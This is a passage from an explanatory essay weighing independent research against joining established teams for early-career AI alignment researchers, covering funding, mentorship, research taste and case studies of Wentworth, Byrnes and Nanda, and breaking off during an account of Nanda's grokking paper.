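# Should Early-Career Alignment Researchers Work Independently or Join Established Teams?

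## What counts as independent research, and what the alternatives are

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend and how to notice when they do not. It is part of AI safety, which also covers deliberate misuse and the security of the systems. Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, while others use mathematics and argument to study systems that nobody has built yet.

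People who want to join the field tend to face an early choice between independent research and a position on an established team, where somebody else largely decides the question. Independent researchers choose their own questions and find their own money, such as savings or a small grant, with no employer or supervisor directing the work. An established team is a research group in a company, nonprofit, government body or university whose experienced staff direct or review the work. An early-career researcher is anyone with little or no record of completed research, such as a 22-year-old student or a software engineer changing profession at 45.

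### Two senses of "independent"

People use "independent" in two senses. The first is self-employment, where a researcher has no employer, does their own taxes, and loses their income when the grant ends. The second is setting their own agenda, meaning the questions they pursue and the methods they use. The two often go together, and much discussion of independence conflates them, but a researcher can have either without the other.

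Steven Byrnes, in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, describes studying the subject in spare time from 2019, then on a grant, and then in a job at the Astera Institute, a nonprofit. The topic hardly changed along the way. Byrnes was writing about alignment and the brain in April 2020, published a fifteen-part series in 2022 on how to make AI safe if engineers build it on brain-like algorithms, and continued that work in the years after. Byrnes therefore has, as an employee, the sort of agenda people associate with grantees. The self-employed stage also came from practical constraints rather than a wish for intellectual freedom. In a comment on Marius Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* (2022), Byrnes explained that he didn't want to move to another city, and few if any suitable organisations would hire remote workers at the time.

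A grantee can have close supervision. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) is a training programme that pairs newcomers for several months with mentors, experienced researchers who regularly review their plans and results. Some scholars then get an extension grant to continue. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker, has paid many individuals to do or learn alignment research. In a report on the LTFF's grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues compared a master's student at Stanford with these extension grantees, who had no university enrolment or employer, and noted that the student might get less direct mentorship in alignment.

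A self-employed researcher can also be a mentor. John Wentworth, Hobbhahn's example of someone whose agenda no existing institution had made a priority, convinced funders to back it and went on to supervise many MATS scholars.

The distinction matters to newcomers because self-employment risks leaving them unable to pay rent, while setting their own agenda risks producing work of little value, since a beginner may pick a poor question and nobody is obliged to tell them.

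### Between the grant and the job

Most newcomers who do not join a team outright end up somewhere between team membership and independence. The most familiar such arrangement is the PhD. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that a PhD takes four to six years and that its main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda. Doctoral students have an institution and a named supervisor, but they may not get much supervision. The guide warns of long periods of work alone with very little feedback, and adds that both what students learn and how well they live depend on a supervisor whose quality they can hardly judge in advance. With a poor supervisor, a PhD student's daily life is much like an independent researcher's, except for access to university resources such as the library.

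Still, in the case of the Stanford student, the LTFF's managers thought a degree would be less hard on someone personally than independent research, because universities offer more social support and more safeguards for mental health. They thought this was more true of master's degrees than of PhDs.

Mentored fellowships and residencies last weeks or months. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that admit people from outside the usual academic and company hiring routes, give them a cohort, a curriculum or a mentor, and either pay them, cover their costs or charge nothing. Most don't require a PhD or earlier publications in machine learning. The Anthropic Residency, however, a paid placement of six weeks to six months, is for established technical leaders. Application windows are short, so someone who misses one may wait half a year or more for the next cohort,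 and this wait is one of the more common reasons people work independently for a while. Hobbhahn thought that joining a programme was "almost surely better" than working alone if its subject overlapped with the newcomer's interests, and advised applying even when competition made the odds poor.

Another option is to do alignment research alongside other work or study. Hobbhahn did this for about a year during a PhD on another subject, then took six months away from the degree to do alignment research full-time. People who take this route lose little if it fails, but they have few hours for research and are tired when they do it.

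Informal collaboration, mostly online, is the loosest of these forms. Hobbhahn describes it as ranging from a short monthly call to working very closely together, and newcomers have to find collaborators themselves by searching forums, posting in chat groups and going to conferences. Such a collaboration can work much like a team. Logan Smith received $40,000 from the LTFF every six months for two years, and during that time published a paper with several others on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable components in a language model. The fund also supported the paper's first author, Hoagy Cunningham. They had colleagues, but they were funded individually, and nobody senior had hired them or could tell them to stop.

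### Research, upskilling and taste

Hobbhahn advises anyone considering a period of working alone to decide first whether they want to do research or to upskill, and how much of each. Research aims to add to or refine what people know. Upskilling is study and practice meant to build skill, and it doesn't have to produce anything new. Hobbhahn found that people who came for advice about independent research often realised during the conversation that they mostly wanted to understand and replicate what others had done.

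A year of work can fail as research but succeed as training, or the reverse. Someone might spend the year rebuilding published experiments and discover nothing, but learn to reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. 80,000 Hours quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which said it would probably want to interview would-be research engineers who could do this and whose interests matched its own. Someone else might publish a small finding using methods they already know and be no more capable than before.

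People run into trouble when they aim for originality before they can recognise it. Jozdien, a commenter on Hobbhahn's essay, tried to produce something entirely new from the start. Jozdien learned from the feedback but lacked the background to tell which ideas were new or which parts would be hard, became discouraged, and put off doing more for a long time. Hobbhahn guesses that a typical grant fails less visibly. The researcher hits an obstacle, cuts the scope, finds the smaller project still too ambitious, cuts again, and writes up a fragment as the money runs out. Readers are kind about the result, but the researcher is dissatisfied with it.

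It is hard to tell whether a disappointing year of independent work was failed research or successful training unless the researcher set the goal beforehand. Almost any such year teaches something, so without a goal set in advance, "upskilling" becomes a name for research that didn't work. Hobbhahn's remedy is to commit from the start to publishing an answer to the research question, even if the answer is that nothing worked. Independent researchers don't receive a certificate at the end, as degree students do, so they have to produce their own evidence of what they did.

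Beginners most often lack research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. How much they need depends on the role. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set its direction, from research contributors, who focus on carrying out the research. In experimental work, contributors need above all to be very good programmers, while leads need stronger taste and a better grasp of theory. The vast majority of leads have a PhD. Contributors can become leads, and at some large laboratories the boundary between the roles is blurring.

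An independent researcher has to be a research lead from the start, while also doing all the work of a contributor. A team can take on the same person as a contributor and let them develop research taste later. This difference seems more important than who pays the researcher, but it does not hold for every kind of work. Theoretical alignment research has few contributor posts, and most of them are probably PhD places, so a newcomer drawn to theory may find hardly any junior roles as an alternative to independence.

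### Who pays, and how many there are

Independent researchers live on savings, grants from funds such as the LTFF, or private donations. Byrnes's grant, which ran from March 2021 to August 2022, came from Beth Barnes, who was a researcher at OpenAI for most of that time, and from a donor lottery. In a donor lottery, donors pool their money and a draw decides who directs it. The LTFF paid out about $5.4 million in 141 grants over the eleven months that Zhang and colleagues cover, or roughly $38,000 a grant. That average includes tuition, computing costs and outreach as well as research stipends.

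The employers are mainly AI companies with safety teams (80,000 Hours puts Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic first), research nonprofits, university groups at places such as Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge, and a few government bodies, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. They pay much more than grants do. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR, a nonprofit that tests what the newest AI models can do. It had 35 staff in August 2026 and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. Barnes said that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of people. The $503,000 is the top of METR's range, and a beginner would be unlikely to get it, so the gap between it and Smith's $80,000 a year probably overstates what grantees give up.

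The field has grown quickly, though nobody has a firm count. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* cites the organisation's own estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022, and a 2025 analysis that put the number at 1,100. 80,000 Hours suspects the later figure is too low, because the analysis included only organisations that call their work AI safety, and guesses that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks. These totals include policy staff as well as technical researchers. LinkedIn reported a 91% rise in AI safety vacancies over twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), but the category is broad enough to include child-safety policy posts at large technology companies, so the rise is weak evidence of more openings for alignment researchers.

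Nobody knows how many of these people are independent, because the counts are organised by institution. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the count from 2022, has a row for "Other" after the named institutions, and someone working from home on savings could appear only there, if at all. Without a total, nobody can say what share of those who try independent research do well at it.

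### The comparison nobody can make

Even with a perfect census, the main difficulty would be working out how a particular newcomer would fare with a grant compared with a job. We can observe only the outcome of the path a person takes, so the evidence has to come from comparing different people. But people choose, or get, different paths for reasons that also affect how well they do.

A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who joined them, not by what happened to them afterward. Suppose a team hires the four strongest of ten applicants, and the other six work alone. Each of the four would finish two papers a year anywhere, and the other six would finish none. After a year, the team members have two papers each and the independents have none, even though working on a team or alone made no difference to anyone's output.

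Hobbhahn describes how this kind of sorting could arise in alignment. Institutions want to hire people who can construct a good research agenda, and those they don't want will probably struggle to do good research alone. This alone would make independents as a group look weak, even if independence did them no harm. But Hobbhahn also lists people who stay outside institutions for reasons unrelated to ability: no group works on their topic, they want part-time hours, or they want to live in a particular place. Grantmakers also sort researchers. The LTFF approved 159 of 825 applications in the period that Zhang and colleagues cover, so the independents it funds have passed a screen that those living on savings never faced. The bias could therefore run in either direction, depending on which independents one looks at.

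Survivorship bias adds a second distortion, because researchers who succeed are more visible than those who quit. Zhang and colleagues believe that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF had funded to work on sparse autoencoders. Anyone who met those researchers at Anthropic would get too favorable an impression of living on a grant, since they wouldn't meet the people who ran out of money and went back to their old professions.

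A fairer test would follow people whom a programme or employer narrowly accepted and people it narrowly rejected, since the two groups start out similar. Even then, some of those rejected would join a team elsewhere.

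## The arguments for originality and for supervision

Nobody can observe the same newcomer on both paths, so people in the field argue mostly from their beliefs about how research works. Advocates of independence think the field needs ideas that existing teams will not produce. Advocates of supervision point out that newcomers usually cannot yet tell a good idea from a bad one.

### A field without agreed concepts

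John Wentworth argued for independence in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), after living on grants for about two years. "Agency" here means whatever makes a system pursue goals.

Alignment researchers are trying to solve a problem that mostly hasn't happened yet, on technology nobody has built. The field is preparadigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet agree on its basic questions, concepts and methods. Researchers lack answers, and Wentworth is fairly sure that their existing "frames", the concepts they use to define the question, are not enough either, so somebody has to find new ones. But senior researchers and organisations have already built strategies on the existing frames, and a team that hires a newcomer generally wants help with its own strategy. On this argument, the new frames have to come from people who understand the field as a whole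 and are not committed to anyone's plan for it.

Wentworth illustrates this with a passage from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, on optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Writers were fairly free to choose their experiments, since no standard set existed, but they ended up addressing rival schools as much as nature. Independent alignment researchers have the same freedom, but they also have to explain at length why they chose their problem and tools, because readers share so few of their assumptions. Without that explanation, funders won't pay them and colleagues won't engage.

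The conclusion is about what the field needs, and a field can badly need new concepts that most beginners can't supply. Wentworth was writing for people who already had roughly graduate-level technical skills and would enjoy working without a template. The claim about teams also has exceptions. Byrnes has pursued a personal agenda as an employee, so taking a salaried job doesn't always mean adopting someone else's frame.

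Since 2021, researchers have gained capable models to experiment on, and newcomers can now join lines of work that have standard methods. But Wentworth does not think the field has found its paradigm. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He uses two invented graduates, each with a few months of support, to explain how this could happen without anyone intending it. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and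 funders keep paying him. After enough rounds of this, most of the people left in the field are working on whatever gives results quickly.

If Wentworth is right, agreement among established teams is poor evidence that they have found the right questions. But Bob could just as well be an independent researcher. Someone on a six-month grant needs a visible result at least as much as someone on a salary, so working without a manager does not remove the pressure toward easy problems.

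Reviewers on the forum LessWrong were divided over the essay. One thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, since people should work where they can make progress, and that the essay mostly expressed a preference for physics-like research. Another found the diagnosis insightful but thought researchers with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem.

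### Important problems and uncommon knowledge

Wentworth thought the most common mistake among people trying to enter the field was having no model of the main obstacles to alignment, or of how their own work would help remove one. His remedy is two questions named after the Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in alignment, and how is the applicant going to solve them? Hamming used to ask the chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important.

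In 2021 Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who could answer clearly would get funding. He didn't think it was the only way in, and he quoted Byrnes, who told readers not to be scared off if they would never describe themselves as aiming for a major contribution. Wentworth still ranked the advice first in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), and expected that people who weren't already convinced would have to learn it the hard way, as he had.

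Able people have usually already attacked the important problems, so a newcomer also needs a new approach. Wentworth advises people to use their "Pareto frontier", meaning the knowledge, or combination of knowledge, that they have and others in the field lack. Someone who knows both evolutionary biology and interface design can notice things that specialists miss without being the best at either. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He also passes on a warning from Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who try to go in a new direction end up going in the most obvious one. Anyone whose background is programming, some machine learning and the blogs that everyone else in the field reads should expect that somebody has already had their idea.

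This advice favours people who have had time to learn something else first. Wentworth noted that the field had drawn largely on undergraduates and had fewer broadly trained people than it should. By 2024 he thought that making progress on the hardest problems required roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not necessarily the credentials. He had tried training people who lacked this background, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. By this standard, a 45-year-old leaving a career in physics has a much stronger case for working independently than a 22-year-old leaving a computer science degree, though neither has any record in alignment. One of the reviewers objected that Wentworth was wrong about how much technical training MATS scholars have.

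### Owning the question

Another argument for independence is that it teaches researchers about their own judgement. They choose the question, write down their reasons and defend them to a funder, and then find out whether those reasons were good. People who carry out somebody else's plan learn whether it worked, but they made few of the decisions, so the outcome teaches them little about their own judgement.

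Wentworth's recommended route into the field includes a lot of this practice. In it, newcomers publish their strategy and the intuitions behind it, with examples, possible tests and a description of what success would look like, and then deal with the replies. He mentors people in the same spirit. In a comment on a later essay, he said he gives his mentees very little direct feedback on their ideas, mainly to keep them from getting used to deferring to him.

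Researchers learn from owning a project only if they find out whether it worked and accept the result. Hobbhahn points out that a supervisor might urge a researcher to drop a failing project, whereas independent researchers have to make that decision themselves, and people often make it too late. His test is to ask how likely further exploration is to change the final decision. Researchers who have defended an idea in public probably find it harder to answer that question honestly. A doctoral student or junior team member can also own part of a question while someone else checks the whole.

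### The same few bad ideas

Wentworth himself complicates the case for independence in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022). He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some way of training one AI to help align another. Newcomers who prefer theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring what people want from what they do, and his own first idea was a variant of it. He uses this pattern to answer those who want funders to pay nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research, much as venture capitalists back many startups. They argue that a few of the people funded will matter far more than the rest and nobody can pick them in advance, so funders should make many uncorrelated bets. Wentworth replies that the bets are correlated, which means a hundred newcomers working alone would produce far fewer than a hundred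 new framings.

Wentworth's impression, based on what he calls very limited data, is that most people take about five years to get from that first idea to something plausibly useful. They get there faster if they look for flaws in their own plans, for example in a group whose members attack each other's proposals. Experience with hard problems in related subjects also helps, although he spent about five years on such problems and thinks they saved him only three or four. He expects slower progress from people who focus on the details of one approach and seldom ask whether it is the right one. He therefore guessed in 2022 that people progressed more slowly at OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research than at DeepMind or the startup Conjecture, where staff held more varied views.

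That summer Wentworth trained about a dozen MATS scholars, and he estimated that the programme saved the median participant about three years. He was judging his own teaching and had no comparison group, so the estimate deserves little weight. He also thought that, to improve, newcomers need people with different views who will argue with them. Someone working alone has to find such people, and a team with a single agenda may not include them.

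### Hobbhahn's paradox

Hobbhahn argues that independent researchers must be able to set an agenda, do basic research, discipline themselves, and evaluate and correct their own work. Most people, he says, learn these skills from mentors during a PhD or on an industry team. Institutions tend to hire people who already have the skills, and those who lack them will probably do poor research alone unless they are especially talented or find a mentor. This seems to imply that almost nobody should work independently. Hobbhahn calls this a "perceived paradox" because he thinks there are many exceptions.

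Some good researchers work independently because no institution pursues their agenda, as with Wentworth. Hobbhahn thought Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, was on a similar path in 2022. He added that such people should aim to become mentors eventually, since an agenda that is new and good enough to attract funding probably deserves more than one person's time. Others work independently because there are too few posts for all the researchers who merit one, a shortage Hobbhahn hoped would be temporary. Still others could get a job but don't want one, because they have other commitments or value complete freedom. Hobbhahn thinks the most obvious candidates for an independent project of less than a year are master's and doctoral students whose main research is on something else, since they already have many of the skills.

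A beginner who has no research experience, could get supervision, and just prefers to work alone does not fit easily under these headings. Upskilling may suit such people better. Hobbhahn recommends published curricula for this, which they can work through alone or with others.

In practice, employability and the ability to work alone don't always go together, although the paradox also relies on their being more or less the same thing. A programmer whom any experimental team would hire might be lost without somebody to choose the question, so a job offer is weak evidence that someone could direct their own research. Rejection by an experimental team is also weak evidence that someone could not do theory, because an original theorist might fail the coding interview.

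Even with the exceptions, Hobbhahn thought the results of independent research varied greatly, with some people excelling and others getting almost nothing from it. He worried that it would become the standard answer for everyone organisations lacked the capacity to take, which would waste talent and put people off the field for good.

### How taste forms, and what a mentor does

Another argument for supervision is that research taste develops slowly. Nanda, who has since mentored many MATS scholars, describes this in a series of essays that begins with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). He thinks taste also covers many smaller decisions during a project, such as which odd result to pursue and which experiment would convince a sceptic.

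Nanda compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, which starts out poor and improves with examples. In research, the examples come at very different speeds. People find out within minutes or hours whether their code runs, and within days whether an experiment was well designed. It takes weeks to learn whether they were right to continue or abandon a project, and months to learn whether the idea was any good. A person might complete only a handful of projects in their first two years, so they get little feedback on how well they choose them. Nanda tells beginners to practise the skills with fast feedback first and to "cheat" on the slow ones by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

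Nanda finds that novices often become convinced of a research direction well before they can recognise bad ones, and that many of the people he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism. Watching some of those ideas fail tends to help. He thinks it is good for people to be wrong once or twice about something that seemed certain to succeed, and he advises them to write down their predictions beforehand so that they can't misremember them. An independent researcher can learn this way too, but may spend most of a grant on one failed idea.

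When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting could make. A mentor can propose the first project, so the newcomer can start before learning to choose projects, which is the skill that takes longest to learn. Mentors also point out earlier work, look for flaws in results that the newcomer is too close to see, and notice when the newcomer lacks a skill they didn't know existed. Nanda thinks that pressing people to abandon a failing direction is among the most valuable things he does for his scholars. A mentor can later vouch for the newcomer to an employer.

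The meetings also provide many more examples of judgement. Nanda suggests that newcomers predict what their mentor will say before asking, then find out why the answer differed. Someone who made five such predictions a week would have 240 comparisons after 48 weeks, but perhaps only three or four finished projects. These comparisons measure agreement with the mentor, though, so their usefulness depends on the mentor's taste.

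### A hypothetical year

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Two equally able newcomers each have 48 weeks to test their ideas one at a time. Each idea independently has a 10% chance of working, and confirming a success takes as long as recognising a failure. One newcomer works alone and needs 12 weeks per idea. The other needs 4, because a mentor spots problems early.

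The newcomer working alone therefore tests 4 ideas and can expect 0.4 successes, while the one with a mentor tests 12 and can expect 1.2. The chance that all 4 ideas fail is 0.9^4, or about 66%, so the chance of at least one success is 34%, compared with 72% for 12 ideas. The two options have equal expected value if an independent success is worth three times as much as a mentored one. If only the first success counts, perhaps because a single good result is enough to get a job, an independent success has to be worth about 2.1 times as much.

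People who favour independence would object to valuing all successes equally. If Wentworth is right that most of the field works on problems that are merely easy, a mentored success on one of them may be worth almost nothing, while a new framing that others adopt could be worth far more than three ordinary results.

People who favour supervision would object to assuming every idea has the same chance of success, since a mentor can steer a newcomer toward better ones. They would probably also call 12 weeks optimistic. The typical grantee Hobbhahn describes never drops the failing idea and keeps shrinking it until the money runs out, so in 48 weeks they would try only one idea, with a 10% chance of success.

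Wentworth's point about newcomers having the same bad ideas undermines another assumption, that ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all of a newcomer's ideas share a fatal flaw, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance of working. The expected number of successes stays the same, but the chance of at least one falls to 30% for a newcomer working alone and 47% for one with a mentor. Testing many ideas quickly helps less when they are versions of one idea, unless the mentor can point out the flaw they share.

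Other changes to the example narrow the gap, and some combinations reverse it:

| Change to the example | Ideas tested, alone / mentored | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Value ratio needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 12 | 0.4 / 1.2 | 34% / 72% | 3 |
| Outside critics help the lone newcomer drop ideas after 6 weeks | 8 / 12 | 0.8 / 1.2 | 57% / 72% | 1.5 |
| The mentor wrongly kills half of the good ideas | 4 / 12 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 34% / 46% | 1.5 |
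| Even with a mentor, each idea takes 8 weeks | 4 / 6 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 34% / 47% | 1.5 |
| Outside critics help, and the mentor wrongly kills half of the good ideas | 8 / 12 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 57% / 46% | 0.75 |

In the last row, the lone newcomer is ahead even if both kinds of success are worth the same. So the better choice depends a good deal on how often mentors are wrong and how much criticism people can get without a mentor.

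The example also favors teams because both newcomers in it test their own ideas. That is realistic for a mentored fellowship or a well-supervised PhD, but a junior contributor on an established team may spend the whole year on one of somebody else's ideas.

### When mentors are wrong

Nanda concedes that many mentors are not great researchers, and that some have poor taste or taste that doesn't suit the newcomer's subject. Even good researchers disagree about which ideas to drop. Wentworth's essay on bad ideas lists training an AI to help align another AI. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger commented that this is not a bad idea at all, and that he would tell newcomers they had named a whole research topic and still needed an idea within it. One version on Wentworth's list was training an AI to interpret another's internals. Three years later, Nanda recommended using language models to automate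 interpretability as one of the field's new opportunities. A newcomer with that proposal could have heard that it was a common mistake, too broad, or promising, depending on whom they asked and when.

Newcomers may also find it hard to spot a mentor's errors. In another comment, Radford Neal imagined a newcomer who suggests one idea after another and hears from someone more experienced why each won't work. One of those reasons might be mistaken, and the field might need somebody who notices. Neal thought people would find it easier to challenge a dismissal they had read in a paper than one they had heard from a mentor. Wentworth answered that he didn't teach this way. He prefers newcomers to look for holes in their own plans among peers. When he did give his scholars several days of intensive feedback, he framed it as learning to predict what he would say, so that they would keep his views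 separate from their own. At least one scholar later predicted his objection correctly and still disagreed with him.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, was less sure that people can keep the two apart. He thought alignment research had on average suffered because too many people had learned to imagine the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, and ended up thinking in a crude version of his concepts. A commenter called GeneSmith worried that if the most talented newcomers compete for the same accelerated training, fewer of them will come to the problems without having heard the standard explanations, and errors in those explanations could last longer in the field.

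Commenters also disagreed about when to give up on an idea. moridinamael feared that people reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when perhaps no idea is. Wentworth replied that critics who describe one way a plan could fail are usually pointing to a whole class of failures. He added that a new domain is certain to bring surprises, so a plan that breaks at the first one will certainly fail. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, countered that people reason badly about such things without experiments, and that the alignment community dismisses potentially useful ideas too fast and often for the wrong reasons. If Pope is right, the row of the table in which mentors kill half of the good ideas may be plausible.

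For a long time, few outsiders could correct the field's mistakes. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Mentors and newcomers have therefore drawn many of their assumptions from the same small community. Working independently doesn't protect researchers from this if they read the same forums and apply to the same funds.

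### Criticism without a job

Newcomers can get some of what a mentor provides without being employed. Hobbhahn recommends that before starting a project, they write two or three pages on its goal, how it would help, the concrete steps, and how it relates to earlier work. They then send the document to someone more senior, mainly to learn whether the project seems worthwhile and is feasible for one person. If they ask too early, they hear objections they could have thought of themselves, and if they ask too late, they may already have wasted months.

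Wentworth noticed that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't seem promising to them, but are much more likely to give an opinion when someone writes to ask for it. Nanda advises writing to a paper's first author, who is often junior and has time, before trying a famous researcher. He suggests asking for a conversation about the work, not for mentorship. In 2025 he also recommended asking language models for harsh criticism, though he doubted they would be very good at finding the holes in a researcher's hypothesis. Models have improved a lot since then, so their criticism is probably more useful now.

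All of these methods rely on the newcomer to ask for criticism, and people who are too attached to an idea are probably the least likely to ask. A weekly meeting with a mentor takes place whether or not the newcomer wants to hear objections that week. Someone who wants to work alone could come closer to this by scheduling feedback in advance, for instance by arranging for the same two people to read a progress note every month and say whether they would continue the project.

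### Theory and experiment

Feedback arrives at such different speeds in experimental and theoretical work that advice for one can be wrong for the other. Nanda wrote his essays on research for people in interpretability, and hoped they would be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops. He suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and working in one- or two-week sprints, then moving to a different project by default. A beginner who managed this alone would get through at least 24 sprints in 48 weeks, compared with the mentored newcomer's 12 ideas in the example. People can learn from experimental results, without anyone's help, that many of their ideas don't work, but they still need someone experienced to notice that an apparently positive result is an illusion or that the question wasn't worth asking.

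Theorists can seldom settle whether an idea is right by experiment, so they depend on other people for most of their feedback, and in a preparadigmatic field those people disagree. Theorists are also prone to a mistake that Wentworth illustrates in *The Field of AI Alignment* with an invented researcher called Carol. She reaches the hard part of her problem, sees nowhere to begin, switches to an easier problem within seconds, and only afterwards finds a reason to think the switch was right. A good critic could catch her doing this, but a worse one might tell her to abandon the hard part because she had nothing to show for six months of work.

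Theorists therefore need criticism more than experimenters do, and have less reason to trust any one critic. A group of peers with conflicting views suits them better than a single supervisor, and they can form such a group without being hired. Most will have to, because theory has so few junior posts. Beginners in experimental work are more likely to have a choice between joining a team and working independently, and they have more to lose by turning down a good mentor.

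## Accounts of independent research that succeeded

Several well-known alignment researchers have done good theoretical and experimental work without an employer. Few of them were beginners working without supervision. John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes came closest. Neel Nanda had already trained on a leading team, Marius Hobbhahn was a doctoral student, and Bart Bussmann published his best-known papers after his trial of independent research, with Nanda as a co-author.

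### Starting without a mentor

Wentworth worked as a data scientist and wrote about agency on LessWrong in his spare time. He never went to graduate school, though he thought his undergraduate courses were a lot like a PhD programme. He quit his job in late 2018, tried a few things over the next year, and got his first alignment grant in late 2019. He later guessed that someone with the same background who knew from the start what they wanted to do would need only a few months. In 2021, at 29, he expected to earn about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day.

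Wentworth's funding has grown a great deal since then. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report lists $35,000 for his research, and in its *December 2021* (2021) report the fund recommended that a private donor give him another $50,000. Its report on the following sixteen months, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a one-year stipend of $180,000 from September 2022. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the evaluators recommended that the investor Jaan Tallinn give $258,000 to research led by Wentworth. That fund had already awarded him $200,000 before the round ended. These sums are not all salary, since the 2025 money is general support and may also pay for other people and costs.

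The $35,000 grant funded work on the natural abstraction hypothesis. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything about it that affects them from its temperature, pressure and volume. According to the hypothesis, most of the world can be summarised in this way, and very different minds will arrive at much the same summaries. If it is true, an AI system would have concepts that roughly match human ones, and researchers could look for those concepts inside it. If it is false, a system might predict the world very well using concepts that nobody can translate.

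Wentworth publishes mostly on LessWrong, where other researchers criticise his posts in the comments. He and David Lorell have worked out mathematical conditions under which a hidden variable in one model can be calculated from its counterpart in another model that makes the same predictions. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems meet those conditions.

Opinions of this work differ. Four of the Long-Term Future Fund's six managers gave the 2021 application the highest possible score, one scored it lower and one did not score it. The fund wrote that Wentworth had produced a huge amount of high-quality work and had influenced top AI safety researchers. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo listed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among a few research directions that many newcomers overrate, and linked to two critiques of it. Ngo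 also told junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or proofs.

Ngo's complaint is partly about the newcomers, who may copy a direction without the knowledge that led Wentworth to it. The theorems also partly meet Ngo's standard. Wentworth has set an agenda, supported himself on it for years and got other people to work on it, but it is too early to tell whether the agenda will help anyone align an AI system.

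Byrnes took less financial risk and had lower ambitions at first. A physicist by training, he took up alignment in March 2019 as an "intense long-term internet hobby", his fourth, alongside a full-time job and children. He didn't know the field, and hoped to become good enough to leave helpful comments on other people's posts. He first wrote a short introductory talk, which he gave to one audience and failed to give to a second. His first original ideas were bad, but he then had different ones and blogged about them for about a year before applying to the LTFF.

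The fund rejected him but told him exactly what was missing in case he wanted to reapply. With so little free time, he found the advice hard to follow and made slow progress. Meanwhile, somebody passed his application around, and a few months later another source offered him funding. This was the grant that began in March 2021, two years after he took up the hobby. He kept his job until the new income was certain, so he never had a gap in employment.

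After the grant ended in August 2022, Byrnes moved to the Astera Institute, where he has continued to study how the brain's built-in drives give rise to social instincts such as compassion, and whether engineers could build something similar into an AI. In September 2022, the LTFF, which had earlier turned Byrnes down, gave Gunnar Zarncke $16,600 to reverse-engineer human social instincts using Byrnes's ideas, according to Bergal and colleagues. This suggests that an early rejection is weak evidence about what a researcher will do later, especially when the rejection comes with specific advice. It doesn't prove that the rejection was a mistake, since Byrnes had done another two years of work by then.

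Neither man had a supervisor in alignment, but both had a technical education and years of work experience. They moved into the field gradually, writing in public while holding paid jobs. Byrnes's account is probably more useful for a typical newcomer, because he describes two years of part-time effort in which his first ideas failed and little depended on them.

### Trained first, independent afterwards

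Nanda has only an undergraduate degree, from Cambridge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that when the pandemic disrupted his plan for a master's, he took a year out and did AI safety internships at three places. He didn't much enjoy any of them, but they convinced him there was useful work to do. Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks, then hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. Nanda left and worked independently for a while before joining DeepMind.

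During that interval he led the research for a paper on "grokking", a pattern in which some networks memorise their training examples but do badly on new ones, and then, much later, fairly suddenly start getting the new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right, but it needed around 10,000 passes through the data before it could do the rest.

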